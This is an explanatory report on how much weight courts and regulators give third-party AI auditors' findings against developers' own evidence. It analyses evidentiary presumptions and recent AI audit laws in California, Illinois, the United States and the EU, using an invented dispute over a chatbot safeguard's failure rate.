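# Should third-party auditors' findings of fact outweigh an AI developer's own evidence?

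## What is an auditor's finding of fact, and what would deference to it mean?

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system, or the company that developed it, and reports what they find. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, define an audit as "the systematic evaluation of a system", often against criteria set in advance. Some audits test compliance with a law or a contract. Others check the developer's claims about the system or monitor its behaviour after release.

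In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. His office calls them the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". But when an auditor and a company disagree about what happened, a judge, a regulator or the other party to a contract still has to decide whose account to start from. Under presumptive deference, the decision-maker treats the auditor's finding as true unless the other side produces enough evidence against it.

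In an invented dispute, a developer sells a chatbot with a safeguard meant to refuse requests for help breaking into computer networks. The developer tests the safeguard on 10,000 requests and reports 20 failures. An outside auditor tests it on 500 requests and reports 10 failures. The developer's failure rate is 0.2% and the auditor's is 2%. Both may have counted correctly, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap this large if they drew their requests from the same pool.

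### Fact, measurement and judgement

The auditor's report in this dispute would contain three kinds of statement. Some record observed facts, for example that on a certain day the auditor sent 500 requests to a named version of the model, and 10 of the replies contained material that the safeguard should have blocked. Anyone with the transcripts can check that. Others describe choices about measurement, such as which requests to send, whether to disguise their purpose, how many attempts to allow on each and whether half an answer counts as a failure. The rest are judgements about adequacy, such as that a 2% failure rate is too high, that the safeguard is unfit for its purpose or that the company broke a duty.

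A finding of fact is a statement about what happened or what is the case, so it excludes judgements of adequacy. Measurement choices are harder to classify because the result depends on them. "Ten failures in 500" is a fact only once someone has defined a failure. If the auditor disguised its requests as homework questions and the developer used blunt ones, the two counts are compatible, and the dispute is about which requests better resemble those the chatbot will receive in use. Accepting the auditor's count commits a court to little, but if the court accepts that "the safeguard fails 2% of the time", it also adopts the auditor's choice of requests, perhaps without noticing.

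The same division appears in work on who should do the auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits any AI audit into developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging evidence, and shows from other industries that different bodies can take different steps. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. A rule of deference could also separate these steps. The court or regulator would accept what the auditor recorded, allow argument about how the auditor measured it, and judge adequacy itself.

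Some disputes involve much less measurement. To find out whether the developer ran a test that its contract required before release, the auditor mostly has to look for the records. Deferring to the auditor's finding then means accepting few hidden choices, though someone may still have to decide whether a shortened test counts as the required one.

### Whose evidence is it?

Writers on auditing disagree on what "third party" means. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use the term only for people who examine a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and call a hired outsider an "external" auditor. Cen and Alur also call an auditor external if it has financial ties to the audited organisation, and independent if it has none. A broader definition is more useful for deciding how much weight evidence deserves. Under it, a third-party auditor is any body outside the developer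 that examines its systems or practices and reports what it found, and who pays the auditor is one factor in how much to believe it.

A developer may hire such an auditor voluntarily, or a statute may require the audit, in which case the developer may still choose and pay the auditor. A regulator or a court may also appoint one. In United States federal courts, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers court-appointed experts. Some auditors, usually academics or journalists, investigate without being asked.

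The route affects both what the auditor can see and what it might prefer to find. Hired auditors get access to the system, as Farley and Lansang observe, but the hope of being hired again can push them towards narrow and favourable findings. Uninvited auditors have no client to please, but they often cannot see the data or the model. The company can also shut them out, as Facebook did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. In the invented dispute, a hired auditor could confirm which version of the safeguard it had tested. An uninvited auditor using the public chatbot might not know whether the developer had changed the safeguard halfway through the 500 requests.

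The developer's own evidence is just as mixed. It includes logs (automatic records of requests and replies), internal test results, staff testimony, and system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its tests and known risks. A log made months before anyone complained is close to bare observation. A system card is written for the public and, like an audit report, combines observations with measurement choices and judgements.

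Internal testers work close to the model and can ask the engineers what a result means. Farley and Lansang acknowledge these advantages but give reasons for caution: no common standard binds internal audits, and a company can choose criteria its system already meets and publish only the results it likes. They add that in-house lawyers may prefer not to find a problem, since knowing about it can create liability. They cite a 2021 case against the advertising company OpenX, in which a human review of an algorithm's decisions supplied the "actual knowledge" that the government needed to obtain civil penalties.

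A developer's evidence therefore deserves more trust when it goes against the developer's interests. An internal test that shows the safeguard failing is credible because the company would have wanted it to work. A favourable test needs more scrutiny, and the absence of bad results may only mean that nobody looked for them.

### A scale of weight

"Deference" can mean anything from reading the auditor's report to being bound by it. Five grades cover most of the range.

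| Weight of the finding | What the decision-maker does with it | Effect in the invented dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | May consider the finding, and may give it no weight | The court reads the auditor's report and remains free to adopt the developer's 0.2% |
| Relevant but not conclusive | Must take the finding into account, and may decide against it | The court has to deal with the 10 failures, but the auditor gets no head start |
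| Entitled to weight according to quality | Must weigh the finding by the auditor's independence, access and method | The 2% counts for a lot if the auditor had full access and disclosed its requests, and for little if it hand-picked the ones it expected to succeed |
| Presumed true until rebutted | Starts from the finding, so that the developer must answer it or lose the point | The court starts at 2%, and the developer's 10,000 tests come in as rebuttal |
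| Conclusive | Must accept the finding | The 2% stands even if the developer can show that the auditor tested the wrong version |

American federal courts set a low bar for the bottom level of this scale. Under Federal Rules of Evidence 401 and 402, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and relevant evidence is generally admissible unless another rule excludes it. In the table, "relevant" also means that the finding must be considered.

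An auditor's finding would get the most deference if it were conclusive, but that is hard to achieve through the rules of evidence. Rule 201 lets a judge in a civil case tell the jury to accept a fact as conclusive only if it is beyond reasonable dispute, and a contested failure rate plainly is not. Agreement offers another route. Méndez, in *California Evidence Code-Federal Rules of Evidence*, notes that California law conclusively presumes the facts recited in a written instrument to be true as between the parties to it, except for recitals of what was paid. He also repeats the state Law Revision Commission's remark that conclusive presumptions are really rules of substantive law. That applies here because, if the auditor's figure binds everyone, the developer's duty changes from building a safeguard that rarely fails to building one that this auditor will find rarely fails.

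Under the first three grades of deference, the decision-maker weighs the auditor's finding along with everything else, and whoever had to prove the point still has to. A presumption changes what each side has to do.

### The two burdens, and what a presumption moves

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence on a point or lose on that point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In most civil cases, convincing the decision-maker means showing that the fact is more likely true than not.

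Suppose an intruder used the chatbot to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. Its claim depends in part on showing that the safeguard let through about 2% of such requests. The hospital starts with both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. If the court admits the auditor's report, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could accept the 2% figure based on it. If so, the hospital has met its burden of production and the question goes to the jury. The jurors may still prefer the developer's figure, and if they find the two tests equally convincing, the hospital loses because it has the burden of persuasion.

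Under a legal presumption, once a party establishes one fact (the basic fact), the decision-maker must assume another (the presumed fact). In Méndez's example, if the sender shows that a letter was correctly addressed and properly mailed, California law presumes that it arrived. For an audit, the basic fact might be that an accredited auditor tested the released version by a recognised method and recorded 10 failures in 500 requests. The presumed fact would be that the safeguard fails on about 2% of requests of that kind.

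If the developer answers with its own 10,000 tests, the outcome depends on which of two American professors of evidence law the court follows. James Thayer, writing in 1898, held that a presumption moves only the burden of production. If the developer stays silent, the jury must find the 2% once it accepts the basic fact. If the developer brings evidence that could support a different finding, the presumption disappears and the jury weighs all the evidence, with the hospital still bearing the burden of persuasion. Edmund Morgan, half a century later, thought this too weak. He held that the presumption survives the developer's evidence, and the jury must find the 2% unless the developer persuades it otherwise. If the two tests are equally persuasive, the hospital loses under Thayer's rule and the developer loses under Morgan's.

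In practice the gap between the two views is wider than that, because a developer that tests its models will usually have some evidence to offer. A Thayer presumption in favour of the auditor would disappear as soon as the developer filed a credible test of the same thing. It would still help against a developer that kept no records or refused to hand them over. The Law Revision Commission, as quoted by Méndez, gave nearly the same reason for having such presumptions, which is that in some cases contrary evidence is so much easier for one party to obtain that the law will not let that party deny the fact without producing it. The logs of a commercial AI model are evidence of this kind. So Thayer's version mainly helps to get evidence out of the developer, and only Morgan's gives the auditor an advantage that lasts through the trial.

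The developer could also dispute the basic fact, for instance by arguing that the auditor tested an outdated version. Under either view, the jury would then decide whether the basic fact is true, and if it is, the presumption would still apply.

### How American law has chosen

Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs presumptions in civil cases unless a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise. The party facing the presumption has the burden of producing evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion "remains on the party who had it originally". Courts and commentators read this as essentially Thayer's position, according to the treatise section *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*.

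According to the committee notes in Justia's *Rule 301*, the advisory committee that drafted the rule had proposed Morgan's approach instead, rejecting the bursting bubble because it gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives sought a middle course, in which a presumption would survive contrary evidence and count as evidence itself. The Senate committee objected that presumptions are ways of dealing with evidence, not evidence themselves, and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. Under the Senate's text, which prevailed, the judge may still tell jurors after the bubble bursts that they may infer the presumed fact from the basic one. The hospital would lose its presumption but keep the auditor's report as ordinary evidence.

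States give presumptions different effects, and under Rule 302 state law determines a presumption's effect wherever it supplies the rule for the claim, as it normally would for the hospital's negligence suit. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the developer would need evidence "sufficient to permit reasonable minds to conclude" that the presumed fact is untrue. Under Indiana Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014), a presumption "has continuing effect even though contrary evidence is received", a provision the federal rule lacks.

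California uses both theories. Sections 603 and 604 of its Evidence Code cover presumptions that serve no public policy beyond helping to decide the case at hand. These follow Thayer and disappear once the other side brings evidence that would support a contrary finding. Sections 605 and 606 cover presumptions that serve some further policy, such as the stability of titles to property. These follow Morgan and place the burden of disproving the presumed fact on the opposing party. All four sections appear in Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009), and Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 604* and *Evidence Code section 605* give the same wording for those two sections as of July 2026.

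An auditor's finding could plausibly fall into either class. The closest match on the lists that Méndez reproduces is the registered process server. California presumes that the facts a registered process server states in the return, the written record of having delivered court papers, are true. A process server is typically a private person paid by one side, much like a hired auditor, and the presumption is of the weaker, Thayer kind. The presumption that officials have regularly performed their duties belongs to the Morgan class. A legislature that favoured auditors' findings to protect the public would have the kind of policy reason that section 605 describes. But as Méndez notes, statutes seldom specify the class, and then the judge must decide. A law providing only that audit findings "shall be presumed correct" would not settle who loses a close case.

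Courts limit the presumptions that legislatures can create. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that treated an injury from a running train as initial evidence of the railroad's negligence, because the inference was rational and the railroad only had to produce some evidence in reply. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia presumption that put the burden of persuasion on the railroad, because it found no rational connection between a mere collision and anyone's negligence. The advisory committee, whose notes Justia reprints, thought that a 1959 decision had removed any doubt about shifting that burden in civil cases. In any event, a presumption about audits looks safer than Georgia's, because recorded failures in a test have an obvious bearing on how often a safeguard fails, as long as the presumed fact stays close to what the auditor measured.

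### Adverse findings and clean findings

The findings discussed so far go against the developer. This report calls them adverse findings, and calls findings that support the developer clean findings. The same statutory wording would affect the two very differently.

Deference to an adverse finding means that the developer has to rebut it. The developer is well placed to challenge the 2% figure because it has the model, the logs and the staff who built the safeguard, and it can rerun the auditor's 500 requests. If the auditor instead reports a single failure in 500, deference protects the developer, and a regulator or the hospital must rebut the finding. The hospital has no logs or engineers, and it may not have access to the version of the model that the intruder used, which the developer may have withdrawn.

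A finding of no violation may also mean less than it appears to. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the examiner starts with an assumption and abandons it only if there is enough evidence against it. An auditor can assume compliance and look for proof of violation, or assume non-compliance and require proof of compliance. Cen and Alur match this starting assumption to the legal presumption and the burden of proof. If the auditor assumed compliance, they may have found no violation because the test was short or their access was restricted. A court that presumed such a finding true would be adding a second presumption in the developer's favour to the one already built into the audit.

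Developers have an obvious interest in this kind of protection. When SB 813 was still an early draft, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to assess whether certification under it could support an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the laws California eventually passed do not require developers to obtain an audit, but that under one of them an audit can help to mitigate liability. A company that can choose whether to be audited, and whether to publish the result, will tend to bring clean findings to court and withhold adverse ones. Farley and Lansang call the public form of this "audit washing", in which selective publication draws attention away from the harm the audit was supposed to reduce.

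## What weight do AI laws now give an auditor's report?

California and Illinois both passed laws on AI audits in the summer of 2026, and neither state requires a court to presume that an auditor's findings are true. California's legislature considered a much stronger rule, the affirmative defence that Pillsbury had noticed in the early draft of SB 813, but it would have helped only companies with clean findings.

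### How SB 813 changed

The version of 26 March 2025 relied on private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), which the state attorney general would designate to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that April, anyone sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if an MRO had certified the system at the time of the injury, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

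If the chatbot in the invented dispute had been certified, the hospital could have proved that the developer was careless and still have lost, whatever the true failure rate. The certificate would also have been a judgement of adequacy rather than a finding of fact, because the bill asked an MRO to certify that developers had used "heightened care" and followed best practice.

In its analysis, the committee objected mainly to the incentives. A company that faces lawsuits for carelessness has a financial reason to keep testing after release, and a certificate would have removed that reason. The defence would also have covered companies that used a certified system. In one of the committee's examples, a fleet operator notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family cannot recover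 damages from the operator or the developer. Companies using certified systems would even have had a reason not to look for dangers, because it would be harder to show that they had caused harm intentionally if they didn't know about the dangers.

The committee had doubts about the certifiers too. MROs would compete for developers' business and could win it by lowering their standards. The bill required the attorney general to consider each applicant's independence from the AI industry, but it set no threshold for independence and left each MRO to audit its own independence. It also barred the attorney general from modifying an MRO's plan, and made loss of designation the only penalty for misconduct. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify, and counted itself among them. A coalition of consumer and children's groups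 thought that Fathom might be the only one. Fathom hoped to issue the certificates that its own bill would make valuable, though this does not refute its arguments.

The same coalition pointed out that the defence depended on whether a certificate was in force on the day of the injury, so it would have held even if the attorney general was already taking action against the MRO and the MRO had begun to decertify the developer. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" too vague, and the trade association TechNet wanted the state to build on established standards bodies instead. Both complained that the bill shut industry out of the MROs.

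The bill's supporters had a reasonable case for using outside experts. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate it well, and that independent specialists could update safety standards as the technology changed while remaining accountable to government. They also expected legal clarity to encourage companies to meet demanding requirements. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that experts could set strong standards without burdening developers with bureaucracy. But these arguments mostly support having expert standards and audits, and do less to show that a certificate should defeat an injured person's claim. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive to seek certification, though nobody had evidence on whether developers would volunteer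 for audits on those terms.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence before the hearing. Under the amendment reproduced in the analysis, a certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of "due care", which only developers could use. A claimant could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This is a presumption of Thayer's kind, and it would have made very little difference in an ordinary contested case. A hospital suing for negligence already bears both burdens, and the evidence it needs for its own case would normally have removed the presumption. The presumption might have helped a developer to dispose of a weak claim before trial, or to resist an inference of carelessness drawn from the accident itself.

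The Consumer Attorneys of California had proposed a simpler approach. Courts already decide whether a defendant acted reasonably, the group said, so a company that met an MRO's standards could offer that as evidence of care, and a court could disregard standards that were too weak. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2026 version of the legislation would then have created a state commission to publish two levels of standards for AI auditors to apply, one for legal compliance and one for more advanced safety practice. The legislature eventually settled on an approach much like the group's, and the final law gives the work planned for the commission to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

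### What the signed law makes relevant

The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, in which section 8898.4(b) contains the only rule about evidence. That rule applies to lawsuits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. In these lawsuits, the fact that someone performed an audit following a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

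The clause covers only the performance of the audit, not the truth of its findings. In the hospital's lawsuit, the developer could tell the jury that an auditor had examined its system under an identified standard, and argue that submitting to such an audit shows reasonable care. The clause would not help the jury decide whether the failure rate was 0.2% or 2%. The general law of evidence determines whether jurors may read the audit report and accept it as proof of what it contains. Mondaq's remark that an audit can help to mitigate liability is therefore right only in a limited sense, because the jury is free to reject the developer's argument.

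The hospital could use the clause too. If the auditor reported 10 failures and the developer released the chatbot unchanged, the fact that an audit took place helps show that the developer had been warned. The law also provides that failing to meet a standard does not create liability "solely" for that reason. The hospital therefore can't base its whole case on a missed standard, but the word "solely" appears to let it use the failure as one piece of evidence among others.

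Section 8898.4(b) mentions the standard used but not who used it. Under the final text, an IVO is an AI auditor the agency has designated for the auditor's expertise in assessing risk and identifying suitable metrics and methods. Read literally, section 8898.4(b) gives an undesignated firm's audit the same status as an IVO's if the firm followed an identified standard. Designation might still help persuade a jury that the auditor was competent, but the legislature gave IVOs' findings no formal advantage over other auditors' findings or the developer's own tests.

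Nobody can hold the designation yet. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must consider whether applicants manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the audited company's control. IVOs may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for considering misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping when it decides whether to end a designation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had criticised the early bill for lacking robust oversight of certifiers. These provisions partly address that criticism, but how strict they are will depend on rules the agency has not yet written.

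### Registration under AB 1405

SB 813 is about expert auditors who seek a designation, but California's companion law, AB 1405, applies to every auditor who does a "covered AI audit". From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in the state's system without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The law's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law.

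That definition is narrower than it may look. It would probably cover an audit of a safeguard if a California statute required the developer to maintain a tested one, but it might not cover the work of a firm that the developer simply hired to send the chatbot 500 hostile requests. Academics who test a public chatbot on their own initiative also seem to fall outside the law, because it defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

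The independence rules apply to the firm and to its individual staff. A firm may not take an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though a reasonable fee for the audit does not count. It also may not audit a system or control that it helped to design or operate. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

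An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The restriction in the signed law ends with the audit, so an auditor could sign a clean report and start negotiating for a job with the developer days later. A decision-maker weighing the report would have good reason to ask whether that had happened.

The provisions most useful in disputes over facts concern the report itself, which must include the results and the documents needed to show their basis. It must also describe the audit's limits, including anything within scope that the auditor did not assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years. In the invented dispute, the report would have to disclose that the auditor never saw the developer's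 logs, if that gap was material. The developer could then challenge the 2% figure more precisely, and the hospital could ask why the developer had withheld the logs.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence requirements if they follow their profession's own standards, and as meeting its report requirements if they also cover the subject matter the law requires. This may bring long-established rules of professional conduct into AI auditing, but it also means two reports under the same law could look rather different.

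Registration, unlike accreditation, does not confirm an auditor's competence. An applicant supplies its name, its certifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information, receives reports of misconduct and may remove an auditor who breaks the rules. Auditors are responsible for ensuring that their own staff are competent. The public registry must prominently state that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state, and SB 813 requires a comparable statement about AI systems and models. AB 1405 has no rule on the weight of evidence, and it would be odd to infer one from a registry that disclaims endorsement. The law does give judges, regulators and customers information they can use to assess an auditor's work, which fits best with the grade of deference in which a finding's weight depends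 on its quality.

### Illinois requires the audit but assigns it no weight

Audits are voluntary under California's SB 813, but Illinois made them compulsory when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must be audited every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

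The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. It also requires reports on new models and forbids materially false statements about risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as testing compliance with the whole Act, as Levi and colleagues do. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is more exact in tying it to the section on frameworks. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, so an audit with no adverse findings would not establish that a developer had reported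 every incident.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed;
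- the names of those involved and any conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The Act does not separate an auditor's findings of fact from its judgements. For example, an auditor can check records to establish whether a developer released a model on 3 March without the assessment that its framework required, but whether the developer "substantially complied" is a judgement about how much departure from the framework the law tolerates.

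The law also gives neither kind of statement any particular weight in evidence. It contains no presumption for or against the developer, and an adverse finding is not in itself a violation that carries a penalty. The violations that do carry one include failing to have the audit done, publish a required document or follow the developer's own framework. The attorney general must bring a civil action to recover the penalty, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If the developer denied releasing a model without a required assessment, the attorney general would presumably start an investigation from the auditor's report, but the state would still have to prove the violation.

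The report may matter indirectly. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that has just received an adverse finding will have more trouble claiming the exemption if it keeps announcing full compliance, because the finding has changed what it knew. This holds whatever weight a court gives the finding as proof of the underlying fact, though the developer could still show that the auditor was wrong.

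SB 315 gives private claimants no new right to sue. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers added an amendment to make this clear. It said other amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the AI developer Anthropic, among others. But Section 30 preserves remedies under other laws. The hospital could not sue for a breach of SB 315, but it could try to use a published audit report in its negligence case, subject to the rules of evidence that applied there.

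### Can Illinois see the whole report?

A finding is hard to test if the reader can see only part of it. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

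The enrolled text supports that reading. Section 10(d)(4)(B) requires the developer to give both offices, on request, access to the report "with redactions", which are subject to the same grounds as those in the published version. Section 15(f)(3) exempts any unredacted version "in the possession of" either office from public records requests. That clause protects a full copy if the state has one, for instance because a developer volunteered it, but does not require a developer to hand one over. The attorney general might still obtain the full report through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep it while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

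The auditor sees more than the state does, because the Act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. However, a developer may require them to review material on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits are understandable where the material could help someone steal a model, but they could leave an auditor with little evidence to support a signed conclusion if the developer disputes it years later. AB 1405's 10-year retention duty addresses this problem for covered audits in California. A court asked to defer to an Illinois finding would need to know what the auditor had been allowed to keep.

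### Federal proposals and a voluntary accord

Congress may replace the state rules. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have full access to company records, personnel and systems, and non-compliance could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

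The draft uses California's name for the auditors, IVOs, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a federal office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would certify them. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* adds that the draft includes a liability shield for IVOs. Depending on what it covers, the shield could encourage auditors to report adverse findings without fear of a lawsuit from the developer, or it could remove a penalty for careless clean findings. Either way, it protects auditors from claims and does not give their findings more weight in a claim against someone else.

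The authors have since split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that review by IVOs is now in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and assigned to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could recombine the bills for a floor vote in December. Trahan's office said the legislation would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. None of these accounts describes a rule on how much weight a court should give an IVO's findings. If Congress sets no such rule, Federal Rule 301 will not supply one, because it governs the effect of existing presumptions and does not create new ones.

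The executive branch chose a voluntary accord over a statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It may lead to more audits, but it does not change the weight a court or regulator gives their findings.

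### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, came closer to using a presumption, though for a different purpose. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs or loans. In an enforcement action by the attorney general, a developer that had met its specific duties under the law was presumed to have taken that care.

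The basic fact was the developer's compliance, which no auditor had to confirm. An audit or the developer's own records could have supplied the evidence. The law also offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation through internal review or adversarial testing while following a recognised risk-management framework, but the company had to prove that defence. Both provisions rewarded developers for what they had done and gave no reason to prefer an outsider's account of it. Colorado's legislature amended the law in 2025 to postpone its start to June 2026, so the 2024 wording is better treated as a model for drafting than as a statement of current law.

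### The European presumption belongs to the standard

The European Union's AI Act uses presumptions more openly than any of the American laws. Article 40 presumes that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, so far as the standard covers those requirements. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The presumption takes effect only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. The same presumption applies to the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie most chatbots.

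Article 40 does little to settle a factual dispute. Suppose a harmonised standard described how to test the chatbot's safeguard and set an acceptable failure rate of 1%. Proof that the safeguard met the standard would create a presumption that it met the corresponding legal requirement. The developer, whose tests found a failure rate of 0.2%, would say the safeguard met the standard, and the auditor, who found a rate of 2%, would say it did not. Article 40 favours neither of them, because it links the standard to the legal requirement, while the auditor's finding is evidence about whether the system meets the standard.

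Article 42 of the AI Act is a partial exception. A high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. An outside body's positive finding can therefore trigger the presumption. But so can a "statement of conformity", which a manufacturer can issue for itself where the scheme allows. The presumption thus depends more on the use of an approved scheme than on the assessor's independence, and the article gives no added weight to an adverse finding.

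Outside certification plays a limited role in the Act as a whole. For most high-risk uses on the Act's own list, which include recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system. Notified bodies, which EU governments authorise to assess products, play a larger role for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI covered by product legislation. The body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem.

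A certificate lets a provider sell its system, but regulators may still investigate the system. Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it, and can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under Article 82, an authority can require action even against a system that complies with the Act, if the system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A valid certificate is useful evidence in such an investigation, but it does not decide the result.

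These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Several of Europe's most developed provisions on certification will start to apply at about the same time as the first Illinois audits.

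For general-purpose models, the Act provides for something closer to an audit by a public authority. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has requested from the provider is not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, which come from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

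The Commission, not the developer, appoints these experts, and the developer cannot bury their results by declining to publish them. But Article 92 contains no presumption that the experts' findings are true. If their evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask for risk-reduction measures under Article 93. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. In the invented dispute, an appointed expert's 2% would probably carry a lot of practical weight with the Commission, but the developer would still have the right to answer with the 0.2%.

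The AI Act's presumptions mainly concern market access and public enforcement. A patient or hospital claiming damages would rely on other rules, including the EU's Product Liability Directive, which has its own presumptions about defects.

The table compares the effect of each measure. "No rule" means that a court or regulator would use its ordinary approach to evidence.

| Law or proposal | Direction of effect | Weight |
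|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version (not enacted) | Protects companies whose systems hold a certificate | Complete defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, amendment agreed in April 2025 (not enacted) | Protects developers whose systems hold a certificate | Presumption of due care that contrary evidence removes |
| California SB 813, as signed | Either side may use it | Performance of an audit to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive; no rule on the findings |
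| California AB 1405 | Either side may use the disclosures about method, limits and access | No rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Exposes developers through compulsory audits and publication | No rule; the attorney general must prove a violation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Would expose large developers to review by IVOs | No rule in the published accounts |
| White House accord | Commits developers to an external auditor | None, and not enforceable |
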